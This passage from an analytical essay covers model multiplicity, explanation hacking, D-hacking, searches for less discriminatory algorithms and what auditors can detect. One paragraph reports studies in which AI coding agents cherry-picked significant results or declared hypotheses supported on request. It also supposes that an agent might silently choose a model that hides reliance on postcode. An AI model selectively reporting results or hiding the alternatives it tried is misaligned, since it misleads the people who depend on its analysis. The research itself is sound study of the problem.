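The main weakness of these experiments is that Sharma and colleagues didn't tune the forest and accepted any model that did at least as well. Suppose the default forest gets 78% of cases right and the best available model gets 82%. A model with the wanted explanation and 78% accuracy would count as a success, even though it makes over a fifth more errors than the best model. It would not qualify if its accuracy had to be within one percentage point of the best model's. The experiments therefore show how often a developer can change the explanation while matching an untuned forest, which is easier than matching the best model.

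The team also measured performance only by accuracy. If 5% of customers leave a company, a model that predicts that everyone will stay is 95% accurate without relying on any feature. Chance also affects comparisons on small test sets. The team held out 200 of the 1,000 cases in the German credit data for testing, so a single case changes the measured accuracy by half a percentage point.

On the other hand, moving the most important feature in a model is a demanding goal. The feature a developer wants to avoid mentioning will often rank third or fourth to begin with, which should make it easier to move. Some of the failed searches might also have succeeded with more time or a wider choice of models.

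Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, extended this work to 28 datasets and two other automated tools, AutoGluon and H2O. They didn't search for a particular explanation. They took the good models that each tool produced and measured how far those models agreed about which features matter most. For each feature, they calculated the share of good models that rank it in their top $k$. Their score is 1 minus the largest of these shares:

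$$\text{XHack} = 1 - \max_{f} \frac{\text{number of good models with feature } f \text{ in their top } k}{\text{number of good models}}$$

A score of 0.6 means that even the feature most often in the top $k$ is there in only 40% of good models. At small tolerances, AutoGluon's scores were close to zero on most datasets. H2O's were much higher and more varied, and the gap remained at larger tolerances. Woźnica and colleagues conclude that H2O users face a considerably higher risk of X-hacking. They acknowledge that they limited H2O to 20 models because of memory errors and measured importance differently for the two tools. These choices may partly explain the difference in scores.

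A low score also offers less protection than they suggest. A score of zero requires only one feature that every good model ranks highly, yet they write that it rules out manipulating the narrative. If every good model has income among its top three features and half of them also have postcode there, the score is zero, but the lender can still choose a model that leaves postcode out of its top three. The score also gives little weight to rare exceptions among the good models, although a developer needs only one such model.

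### Reversing one person's decision

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used a stronger reference model and looked at decisions instead of explanations. They called selection "soft manipulation" and tested editing separately. Their four datasets cover home-equity credit applications (HELOC), rearrest within two years (COMPAS), income in the US census (Adult) and German credit.

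To imitate an honest developer, the researchers trained models from several families, with various data choices and settings, and picked the one with the best Brier score on validation data. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. This search covered more than 600 candidates per dataset, including versions of the models with differently adjusted probabilities. To imitate a motivated developer, they trained at least 2,398 models per dataset and kept those whose Brier scores were within a given percentage of the reference model's.

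They then measured the share of people in a separate test set whose decision was reversed by at least one model their search found. They call this share "reach", which is the ambiguity among those models.

| Dataset | People tested | Good models at 1% tolerance | Reach at 0.1% | Reach at 1% | Reach at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1,899 | 56 | 0% | 12.8% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS | 563 | 275 | 25.4% | 38.4% | 75.8% |
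| Adult | 9,761 | 90 | 1.7% | 4.6% | 18.3% |
| German credit | 200 | 26 | 41.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% |

(For HELOC, reach is zero at the smallest tolerance because no model in the larger pool came that close to the reference.)

Twenty-six good models reversed almost half of the German credit decisions, while 90 good models reversed fewer than 5% of those in the census data. The size of the dataset probably explains part of the difference. With only 200 validation cases, models can easily be within 1% of each other by luck, so some of the 26 might do clearly worse on new applicants. But a real lender with 1,000 past loans would have the same problem, and an applicant who objected to its choice would find it hard to prove that another model was better.

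Like ambiguity, reach doesn't measure how many decisions a single model could reverse. It is more relevant to a dispute about one person, where the lender might defend a refusal by producing a good model that agrees with it. Even then, reach overstates what the lender can do, because it counts reversals in both directions, and the lender benefits only when a good model refuses someone the reference model would approve.

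Chou and colleagues didn't measure how often the same pools contained an explanation the developer wanted. In Brunet and colleagues' comparisons, the main reasons for a decision about a person differed between good models much more often than the decision itself did, so a search for a different explanation would probably succeed more often than a search for a different decision.

### Adding more performance checks

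A developer that has to meet several performance standards has fewer models to choose from. Chou and colleagues added four checks to the Brier score:

- AUC, the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.
- Whether the average prediction matches the average outcome.
- Whether predictions are too extreme or too close to 50%.
- The impact ratio, which divides the rate of favourable decisions in the least favoured group by the rate in the most favoured group. A model failed if its ratio was significantly worse than the reference model's. (This check didn't apply to HELOC, which has no data on protected groups.)

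| Dataset | Reach at 1% tolerance, Brier score only | Reach with the extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The checks reduced reach by about two-fifths on COMPAS and slightly more than a quarter on the other datasets. When Chou and colleagues left out the AUC check, reach rose by 3.4 percentage points on HELOC and 1.2 on Adult, almost cancelling the reduction. On the German data, calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) mattered more than AUC, and leaving out that check raised reach by 9.5 points.

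Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, misreads the 9.5 points as evidence that adding a calibration check made manipulation easier. Reach rose when Chou and colleagues removed the check. Cavus's own experiments test the optional step of rescaling a model's probabilities after training to improve calibration. Across nine credit datasets, rescaling usually made good models agree more often about individual applicants. On two small datasets, including the German one, it increased both their disagreements and their calibration errors. A developer can choose whether and how to rescale, which gives it another way to get different decisions from the same trained model. Cavus didn't measure how many decisions a developer could reverse through this choice alone.

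### Changing a headline estimate

Selection can also change a figure that summarises many predictions. Chou and colleagues studied 17,910 fire days in California between 2003 and 2020. On 380 of these days, a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. They trained models to predict this extreme growth from weather, vegetation and terrain. They then changed the temperature and dryness of each day to pre-industrial values and had the models predict again. The share of the risk due to climate change, called the fraction of attributable risk, is

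$$FAR = 1 - \frac{\bar p_1}{\bar p_0}$$

where $\bar p_1$ is the average predicted risk in the pre-industrial climate and $\bar p_0$ is the observed frequency of extreme days, about 2.1%.

The reference model estimated 0.32, which means about 258 of these days would have had extreme growth in a pre-industrial climate, instead of 380. Among the models within 1% of its Brier score, estimates ranged from −0.11 to 0.48. The lowest estimate implies about 422 extreme days without climate change, which would mean that climate change reduced the risk, while the highest implies about 198.

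These models could disagree so much because the Brier score tests them only on present-day weather, while the estimate depends on predictions for a climate that the fire records don't cover. The lender's two models similarly agreed about most real applicants but disagreed about unusual combinations of income and postcode.

Part of the range may come from poor calibration. The formula compares the model's pre-industrial predictions with the observed frequency, not with the model's own predictions for the present. If a model overestimated the risk by 11% in both climates, it would predict no effect of climate change, but the formula would still give −0.11.

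The extra performance checks limit this kind of error, and they narrowed the range to between 0.01 and 0.32, with the reference model at the top. A company facing a lawsuit over its emissions could still pick a good model from this pool that attributed almost none of the risk to climate change, but its opponents couldn't find one that attributed more than the reference model did.

The checks also needed their own tolerances. Every wildfire model, including the reference model, failed the AUC rule used for the other four datasets, so Chou and colleagues relaxed the rule for the wildfire dataset.

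Climate lawsuits usually concern a single event, and the choice of model matters even more there. For 89% of the 380 extreme days, at least one good model reversed the sign of that day's estimate, and the extra checks reduced this only to 72%. An estimate above 0.5 means that climate change has more than doubled the risk, which is typically the legal bar for holding it responsible. At least one good model gave an estimate above 0.5 for 69% of the extreme days, or 36% with the extra checks, so the choice of model could also help the people suing.

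All of these results come from public tabular datasets, and Chou and colleagues warn that language and vision models may behave differently.

### Selection without intent

Neither team reports a developer doing this in practice. Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence of X-hacking "in the wild", and Chou and colleagues say it may be impossible to tell how often such selection happens. The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, because the chosen model doesn't show which others the developer tried. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the same difficulty when a developer keeps one model and chooses among counterfactual explanations of it. A developer can share its code and let others reproduce its results, yet still leave out the alternatives it tried.

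Developers have an incentive to choose a model for its explanation, especially in litigation. Chou and colleagues also mention banks that choose risk models with lower estimates of risk, citing a US Senate report on JPMorgan Chase's derivatives trading. But those banks would be choosing a model for its convenient output, which doesn't show that anyone has chosen one for its explanation.

A developer can also select a model for its explanation without meaning to, as p-hacking illustrates. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level still finds a "significant" one about one time in 20. An analyst who tries 14 independent tests therefore has about a 51% chance of at least one false positive. A similar calculation applies to models. If a share $q$ of good models gives the wanted explanation, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen ones include at least one of these is

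$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If 5% of good models give the explanation a developer wants, training 14 good models will produce at least one that does about half the time, and training 100 will do so more than 99% of the time. A lender that routinely trains 100 models will therefore often have several explanations to choose from, even if it wasn't looking for them.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a single analysis can have the same problem as a search through many if its details depend on the data. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, gives the example of a researcher who notices a striking pattern among men but not women, and then tests only that comparison. The researcher can truthfully say they ran only one test, but would probably have run a different one if the data had looked different. Gelman adds that choices in data processing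 create the same problem as choices in analysis.

Suppose the lender's analyst trains a model that ranks postcode first. That looks wrong, so the analyst cleans the address data more carefully and trains another model. This one ranks income first, and the analyst stops. The analyst has trained only two models and had a good reason for each step. But if the first model had ranked income first, the analyst would probably not have cleaned the data again, so the explanation still influenced the choice of model.

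AI coding agents can make such choices with little supervision. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked them for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, while a test fixed in advance would give one about 5% of the time. Asking for something "compelling" invites a positive result, but the researchers didn't tell the agents to mislead anyone. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, one agent tried to restrain its own search, but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its original analysis again when that analysis gave a significant result. Another agent, however, consistently chose the same analysis on data about the minimum wage.

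Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that instructions could change an agent's conclusions without much changing its estimates. They had the agents Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces support for social policy. When they told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates stayed about the same, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, so it normally had many results to choose from.

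Neither study asked an agent for a model with a particular explanation. But Chou and colleagues warn that an agent pursuing the objective it was given could select models this way without its developer intending it. Suppose a lender asks an agent for an accurate model whose decisions are easy to justify to customers. The agent may train dozens of models and return one that hardly uses postcode, and the lender may never learn that the others relied on it.

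## Is an explanation misleading if the model was chosen for it?

Suppose a lender trains a few hundred good models, deploys one that hardly uses race, and truthfully says so in public. Sharma and colleagues still describe this kind of selection as "lying through omission", although they point out that another developer could have found the same model innocently. Whether a true statement misleads people depends on what they conclude from it.

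### What follows from "this model hardly uses race"

People who hear that statement might draw any of three conclusions:

- The model doesn't take race as an input to its decisions.
- The model's decisions don't differ by race.
- Race isn't needed to predict who will repay.

Selection leaves the conclusion about inputs intact. If the model gives race a weight of zero, changing an applicant's recorded race can't change the decision, whatever the lender's reason for choosing that model. (A reliance of 1.00 isn't quite enough to establish this, as an earlier example showed.)

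The conclusion about decisions is weak even without selection, because other features can carry much of the same information as race. Selection weakens it further, because a lender searching for accurate models that hardly use race will tend to find ones that use another feature in its place.

The conclusion about prediction is partly right. The chosen model does show that someone can predict repayment about as well without race, given the other features. But people may also take the statement to mean that race has little to do with repayment, or that most good models would ignore it. How well the model supports those claims depends heavily on how the lender chose it. Suppose that 95% of good models hardly use race on dataset A, but only 5% do so on dataset B. A lender that picks a good model at random is 19 times as likely to get one that hardly uses race on A as on B, so getting one is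 strong evidence that most good models hardly use race. A lender that trains 100 good models and searches them for one that hardly uses race will succeed more than 99% of the time on either dataset, so its success is almost no evidence about the other good models.

### How income can stand in for group membership

The two-feature example shows how little a model's predictions may change when it stops using group membership. As before, the true weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0.3, their correlation $\rho$ is 0.95, and the lender accepts any linear model whose loss is within 1% of the best. Income is still $x_2$, but $x_1$ now records which of two equally large groups an applicant belongs to, with +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Since $x_1$ still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the earlier losses and reliances don't change.

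Since $x_1$ is always +1 or −1, the correlation fixes the average income of each group, at 0.95 and −0.95. For a model with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the gap between the two groups' average predictions is therefore

$$\text{gap} = 2\beta_1 + 2\rho\beta_2.$$

The first term is the direct effect of group membership, and the second is the effect through income. In the balanced model these are 0.60 and 0.57, which add up to a gap of 1.17. Dropping group membership removes the 0.60, but when the lender refits the model, the weight on income rises from 0.3 to 0.585. This increases the effect through income to 2 × 0.95 × 0.585, or 1.11. Dropping group membership therefore lowers the model's reliance on it from 1.18 to 1.00 but reduces the gap by only 5%.

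This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Refitting raises the weight on income by $\rho\beta_1$, so the gap falls by

$$2\beta_1 - 2\rho(\rho\beta_1) = 2\beta_1(1-\rho^2),$$

while the loss rises by $\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)$. Both contain the factor $1-\rho^2$, which is small when income is a good substitute for group membership. The redundancy that lets the lender drop the feature cheaply also preserves the gap. If the correlation were only 0.5, dropping group membership would halve the gap, but it would also raise the loss by 6.75%, far outside the tolerance.

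The decisions barely change either. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose predicted repayment is above average, and incomes are normally distributed within each group. The balanced model approves almost everyone in the richer group and almost no one in the poorer one. The income-only model approves 99.9% of the richer group and 0.1% of the poorer one. The switch helps that 0.1%, who have above-average incomes.

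Two groups whose incomes hardly overlap would be very unusual, but in a real application $x_2$ can stand for all the other features combined, such as address, occupation and spending. Together, these may identify someone's group far better than income alone.

The gap doesn't prove that the lender is treating anyone unfairly, since actual repayment in this example also differs by 1.17 between the groups. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people involved in checking US lenders' models for discrimination. One lawyer said their institution considers a model low-risk if its predictions don't widen the historical differences in default rates, and both of these models would meet that standard. But someone who took "hardly uses group membership" to mean that the two groups get similar decisions would be badly wrong.

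A lender that wanted a smaller gap would choose a different model:

| Model | Weight on group | Weight on income | Loss | Reliance on group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| balanced | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.000 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| income-only | 0 | 0.585 | 1.009 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| smallest gap | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.010 | 1.12 | 0.97 |

The last row has the smallest gap of any linear model within the tolerance, 17% below the balanced model's. Yet it relies on group membership more than the income-only model does, so its explanation looks worse. (US lenders couldn't use it, because the law bars them from using race or sex as an input.)

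Black, Raghavan and Barocas warn that reformers who get a feature removed may find that the disparities remain. They note that proposals to remove nonviolent arrests from the criminal histories used in risk assessment tools seem to assume that this would reduce racial disparities in the predictions. They also warn that a developer could deliberately look for a model that uses only unobjectionable features but still makes the predictions the developer wants, which would make those predictions harder to challenge.

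### Good reasons to choose a model for more than accuracy

A lender can still reasonably choose a model for a property other than accuracy. When many models are equally accurate, choosing on accuracy alone leaves their other properties to chance. Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that accuracy can't justify refusing an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved. The lender needs a further reason for its choice, and that the model is fairer or that people can check how it works are much better reasons than none.

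Simplicity is one such reason. Rudin and colleagues tested several kinds of model on credit data that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, had released for a competition on explaining black-box models. A single decision tree with seven leaves got about 72% of cases right, roughly the same as boosted trees (72.3%) and an eight-layer neural network (72.2%), although the organisers had thought that no model could be both accurate and simple enough to understand. A lender that picks this tree because customers can follow it has chosen a model for its explanation, and its customers are better off because they can trace their own path through the tree, whereas a list of the main factors behind a black-box decision may be incomplete or wrong.

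Even so, a simple model can leave out a factor that other good models rely on. The most accurate model in the same comparison was an interpretable one that adds up several small scores. Its reliance on how much of their credit limits people had used was 1.00, compared with 1.23 for logistic regression. A lender that chose the interpretable model would give customers an honest and complete account of that model, in which their card balances apparently hardly mattered. But customers shouldn't assume that other lenders' models ignore their balances too.

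A lender can also choose a model that makes it easier for refused applicants to succeed next time. Much of the research on helping these applicants keeps the model fixed and looks for the most useful advice to give them. Black, Raghavan and Barocas suggest that a developer could instead pick an equally accurate model that relies less on things people can't change. This changes what applicants have to do to get a loan, as well as what the lender tells them.

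### Searching for less discriminatory models

Fairness is the most developed of these uses. A less discriminatory algorithm is a model that serves the developer's purpose about as well as the current one but produces a smaller gap between groups, usually in the share of each group it selects. US regulators have disagreed about whether such an alternative must be equally effective or only roughly as effective, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024).

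Retraining a model can greatly change the gap in selection rates between groups. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, repeatedly trained three common types of model on income, employment and mortgage data. The gap between White people and everyone else often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. In most cases, choosing the model with the smallest gap reduced accuracy only slightly. The search could stop after about 60 models, because each new one then improved the result by only hundredths of a percent on average.

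Hays and colleagues measured each model's gap on the full dataset from which they had drawn its training sample, so these differences weren't just luck in a small test set. However, each sample had only 3,000 people, and the researchers expect models trained on more data to vary less. A large bank might therefore gain less from retraining.

A direct search can do better. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai and colleagues started with the most accurate decisions they could make and reversed the ones that closed the gap with the least loss of accuracy. They could eliminate the gap by giving up less than half a percentage point of accuracy on German credit data and a set of health records, and slightly more than two points on census data about income. On the German data, they also drew models at random with a tolerance of two points. Taking the fairest of 40 would reduce the gap by about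 46%.

These figures are possible in principle, but a lender may not be able to achieve them, because Dai and colleagues didn't limit themselves to decisions that an ordinary model could produce. Their direct search also uses group membership to decide which decisions to reverse. As in the two-feature example, a lender may prefer not to publish the explanation of the model with the smallest gap.

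Lenders' searches are usually much narrower in practice. Most of the people who described their methods to Black, Bogen and colleagues remove one feature at a time and retrain the model. This may work poorly when the remaining features can stand in for the missing one. A few build thousands of models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1–2% of the best.

Some modelling teams refuse to accept any loss of performance. One interviewee described colleagues who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let models get 2.5% or 5% worse over time before retraining them, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. A developer may therefore choose a strict tolerance more because of what they want to avoid than because of any real difference in performance.

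### D-hacking

A developer searching for a fair model can also end up with one that only looks fair. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) define the term as choosing a model because it does well on a fairness measure in a particular sample, when the result won't hold more generally. Like p-hacking, it can be deliberate or accidental.

They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software that tries to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women. That training counts as editing, but choosing among the results is selection. They randomly split the data into training and test sets ten times and measured the gap on each test set. The table shows each type of model's average gap, and its gap on the split where logistic regression did best.

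| Model type | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on the most flattering split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

On average, logistic regression was the least fair by a wide margin, but a developer who reported only its most favorable split could present it as the fairest of the four. The same thing happened on the German credit data, where logistic regression again had the largest average gap, 9.2%, but a gap of only 0.8% on one split. Two datasets with ten splits each are enough to show that D-hacking is possible, but not how common it is.

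A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a test set has 500 people from each group, and the model approves about half of them. The measured gap then has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If a lender trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and tests each on a different sample of this size, the lowest measured gap will be about 2 points on average. The lender deploys that model, and in use the gap is 10 points again. (If the lender tests every model on the same people, the errors partly move together and the effect is smaller.)

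When the models' true gaps do differ, part of the improvement is real. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the measurement errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and both are normally distributed, the share of the chosen model's apparent advantage over the average model that will last is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 3.2 points, half of the advantage disappears. If the test set has 100,000 people instead of 1,000, $\sigma$ drops to about 0.32 points and 99% of the advantage remains. A lender with plenty of data can therefore avoid most of this loss.

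More data of the same kind won't help if the model is used on different people. Black, Gillis and Hall also trained and tested models on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and applied them to a more rural part of the region. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. The random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County, at 1.0%, but outside it the support vector machine had a smaller gap (2.7% compared with 5.9%). They repeated this with income data from California and Tennessee. All eight gaps in the two experiments were larger in the new place.

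Similarly, some researchers who reported fixing an unfair model may have started with one that happened to be less fair than average. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Cooper and colleagues (2024), who trained models on many resamples of datasets often used to study bias. Averaging these models gave predictions that were already fair.

D-hacking differs from fairness hacking, which can change only the report and leave the model and data as they are. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes fairness hacking as testing a model on many fairness measures and reporting only the ones it passes, or changing which personal attributes the analysis covers.

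### Does the property hold for new people?

If a developer chose a model for a property other than accuracy, these arguments suggest testing whether that property holds in the model's behaviour towards new people, or only in its explanation or on the data used to choose it.

The seven-leaf tree passes this test because it sorts every new applicant into one of the same seven leaves, so it stays as easy to follow as it was when the lender chose it. A model chosen for its small gap passes if the gap stays small among later applicants, which doesn't happen with a D-hacked model. When a lender chooses a model because it gives refused applicants a realistic way to succeed, the model passes if those who follow the advice and reapply get loans.

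When a lender chooses a model because it hardly uses race, whether the explanation is misleading depends on what the lender uses it to claim. If the lender claims only that race isn't an input, the claim holds for every new applicant. If the lender presents the explanation as a sign that different groups get similar decisions, it would be misleading for the income-only model in the two-feature example. That model's explanation is correct on new data too, but its decisions are nearly the same as before.

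The test is the same whatever the developer's motive. Take the lender that chose its income model to avoid awkward questions about postcodes. An applicant with a typical income and an unusual postcode has a 14% predicted chance of default under that model and 36% under the postcode model, so the choice gets this person a loan. Even if the lender only cared about appearances, the explanation describes a real difference in how it treats people. But if the two models make the same decision for 99% of applicants, the choice changes the explanation far more than it changes outcomes, and the lender shouldn't present the choice as a reform.

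Black, Raghavan and Barocas similarly recommend that developers write down and justify the criteria a model must meet, and that these criteria specify the behaviour they want. If the aim is a small racial disparity, the criterion should limit the disparity itself rather than ban a feature in the hope of reducing it. Their example for a loan model requires at least 95% accuracy and a similar true positive rate (the share of people who would repay that the model approves) across groups. It also restricts the model's inputs to recent banking activity. Restricting inputs can be worthwhile for its own sake, for instance because people object to a lender using certain information, but it can't replace checking outcomes.

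Checking how a model will treat new people is hard. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that an absurd model can score well on almost any fixed set of measurements. For example, a rule could approve exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every recent applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap in approval rates between groups on the recent data, but no lender could use it. The paper concludes that a less discriminatory model has to be one that people can reasonably expect to do well on new cases. When no unused data are left, it suggests considering the model's simplicity, since simpler models tend to hold up better on new cases.

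Some of the evidence is also delayed or never available. Laufer and colleagues note that a lender can take years to find out who repays, and never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can measure the gap in approvals among new applicants immediately, but can only partly check whether the model is still accurate. Even the gap may be uncertain, because many lenders are reluctant to ask applicants their race. Some estimate it from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates affect the measured gap.

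## What would an auditor have to see to detect the choice?

Suppose the lender trained 300 good models and deployed number 217 because it hardly uses postcode. Nothing is wrong with number 217 itself, so an auditor can detect the choice only by learning something about the other 299. Chou and colleagues compare four levels of access, each adding to the one before, and consider what an auditor could detect at each:

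| The auditor receives | Editing | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | missed | missed |
| Also the right to query the model | missed | missed |
| Also the training data and code | detected | missed |
| Also a plan registered in advance | detected | detected |

They reached these conclusions by reasoning about what each level contains and did not test real auditors. They also assume that developers will describe their work vaguely but won't risk an outright lie.

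### Documentation and queries

The lender's documentation might state that the team compared a range of models and settings and chose one that performed well. That is true of number 217, but it would also be true if the lender had picked the most accurate of the 300. An auditor can check a more specific claim. If the lender says it chose the model with the lowest validation loss, a single discarded model with a lower loss disproves the claim. A developer that wants freedom to choose among the models therefore has a reason to stay vague.

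The auditor can test the deployed model directly by querying it with changed postcodes for 1,000 applicants and checking whether its predictions change. Model 217's predictions hardly change, just as the lender reported.

Queries are also enough to check many claims about outcomes. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and used a neural network to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 generally reduced the estimate's error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditor's network was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. So without seeing inside a model that hardly uses race, an auditor could still discover that it treats racial groups very differently.

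Internal access mattered more in another experiment, where the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guess which answers were false. With the raw score and all the hidden layers, the auditor's chance of rating a false answer as more suspicious than a true one rose from 50% to about 69% on average. But the lender doesn't need to falsify anything, because it can supply number 217's true outputs at every layer. Goyal and colleagues didn't test selection, though they suggest extending their method to documentation and logs.

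### Why retraining the model proves so little

An auditor who has the code and data can retrain the model. Write $A_1, \dots, A_{300}$ for the lender's training procedures, each with its own data cleaning, model type, settings and seed, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the past loans. The lender gives the auditor $\mathcal{D}$, the procedure $A_{217}$ and the deployed model $f$. The auditor runs the code and checks whether

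$$A_{217}(\mathcal{D}) = f.$$

The two sides of the equation match exactly, including every Shapley value. They would also match if the lender had trained only this one model, because the equation doesn't involve the other 299. The match therefore gives the auditor no evidence about whether the lender selected its model.

An auditor who retrains the model from the lender's code can detect hand edits to the trained weights, because either the code would contain the edit or retraining would give different weights. Cryptographic proofs of training let a developer show that a model came from a training run without sharing the data. Like retraining, they cover only the run that produced the model, so they don't reveal any other runs.

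An auditor may be unable to reproduce even an honest lender's model perfectly. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) changed only the graphics processor's arithmetic, keeping the language model, its inputs and its decision thresholds fixed. A common faster setting changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and only some of these decisions were the same on both. Strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none. They also cite research in which training on different hardware changed a model's accuracy and its disparities between groups. A small mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the auditor used the same hardware and settings as the lender.

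The code might still contain hints. Sharma and colleagues suggest drawing the steps of an analysis as a graph and counting the changes needed to turn it into the analysis the developer reported, or into one that is standard in the field. An odd step, such as dropping every applicant with more than two past addresses, would stand out. They acknowledge that extracting the steps from code or text is difficult, and that published analyses may not represent best practice. The method is also poorly suited to detecting X-hacking, because the developer chooses only steps that a reviewer would accept.

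Development records would help more. Training logs, version histories and bills for computing time could show that the lender trained 300 models. But the lender keeps these records, and can leave some out or never create them. Even a complete log would show which models the lender trained but not why it chose number 217. If the log showed that this model ranked 140th for accuracy, though, the auditor would have good reason to question the choice.

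### What a registered plan adds

An auditor can check the lender's choice against a plan made in advance. Suppose the lender lists 300 configurations and commits to deploying the one with the lowest validation loss. The auditor can run all 300. If configuration 12 has the lowest loss but the lender has deployed configuration 217, the auditor has found a breach without guessing anyone's motives.

Chou and colleagues' test is whether the disclosed model comes from the registered search plan. That test isn't strict enough on its own, because model 217 would pass it as one of the 300. The lender also has to state in the plan how it will choose among the models it trains, including when several are almost tied.

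A lender that already has the loan data can search it privately, find model 217, and then register a plan that leads to that model. The plan is more convincing if the lender registers it before seeing the data or uses new data to select the model.

### Explanation histograms

When there is no plan, an auditor who has the data can train many plausible models, compute the same explanation for each, and plot the results, marking where the lender's figure falls. This is a better use of data access than retraining the lender's model. Sharma and colleagues call the plot an explanation histogram. They say a figure far out in the tail, or outside the distribution, is "consistent with" explanation hacking.

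Suppose the lender reports that postcode accounts for 3% of its model's total attribution. The auditor trains 200 models that are about as accurate as the lender's. Postcode's share is between 10% and 25% in most of them, and only four have a share of 3% or less. If the lender had obtained its model in the same way as the auditor obtained these 200, the chance of so low a figure would be about

$$\frac{4+1}{200+1} \approx 2.5\%,$$

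where the added ones count the lender's own model. With only 200 models, this is a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the true share of such models runs from about 0.5% to 5%.

The result shows that the lender's explanation is unusual compared with those of the models the auditor trained, and that the lender could have deployed an equally accurate model that relies much more on postcode.

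The probability that the lender selected its model also depends on how common selection is, so a figure this low doesn't establish a 97.5% chance. Suppose there are 1,000 lenders, every lender that selects its model gets a figure this low, and 2% of the others get one by chance. If 100 lenders select, the auditor flags those 100 and about 18 of the other 900, so 85% of the flagged lenders selected. If only ten select, the auditor flags those ten and about 20 others, so only a third of the flagged lenders selected. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

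The more features an auditor checks, the more likely they are to flag an honest lender by chance, which is the same problem that underlies p-hacking. If the auditor checks 20 features whose attributions vary independently, and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, they would flag about a third of honest lenders.

The auditor also decides which models count as plausible, and this can matter more than anything else. Suppose that 20 of the 200 models are linear, the other 180 are tree-based, and all four models with a low figure are linear:

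| Models the auditor counts | As low as the lender's | Share |
|---|---|---|
| all 200 | 4 | 2% |
| linear models only | 4 | 20% |
| tree-based models only | 0 | 0% |

A lender that has always used linear scorecards could reasonably argue that only linear models are relevant, and among those its figure is unremarkable. An auditor who regards linear models as outdated would find the figure entirely outside the distribution. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) uses the term "auditor prior" for the set of models that an auditor can reasonably expect to see, given what they know about the task, and applies it to platforms that show auditors a different model from the one their users get. The result of an explanation histogram depends largely on the choice of prior.

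This choice can depend on the software without the auditor noticing. Woźnica and colleagues compared two automated tools that build different kinds of model. AutoGluon's good models were mostly tree-based, in similar proportions at every tolerance. In H2O's set, neural networks rose from 12.4% of the good models at a 1% tolerance to 29.9% at 15%. An auditor using H2O could therefore change the histogram just by allowing a larger loss of accuracy.

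Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the models an auditor explores may not be representative, and recommend using knowledge of the field to guide the search. They present the histogram as a way to see how sensitive an explanation is to choices in the analysis, not necessarily to reconstruct what the developer did.

The histogram can also miss selection. If postcode is outside the top three features in 30% of good models, a lender can pick one of these models and its figure will look ordinary. This is less serious than missing a rare explanation, because an explanation that 30% of good models share is less misleading about the rest. It is more worrying if the auditor's search happens to produce many models like the lender's, because a rare explanation will then look common.

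### Detecting cherry-picked counterfactuals

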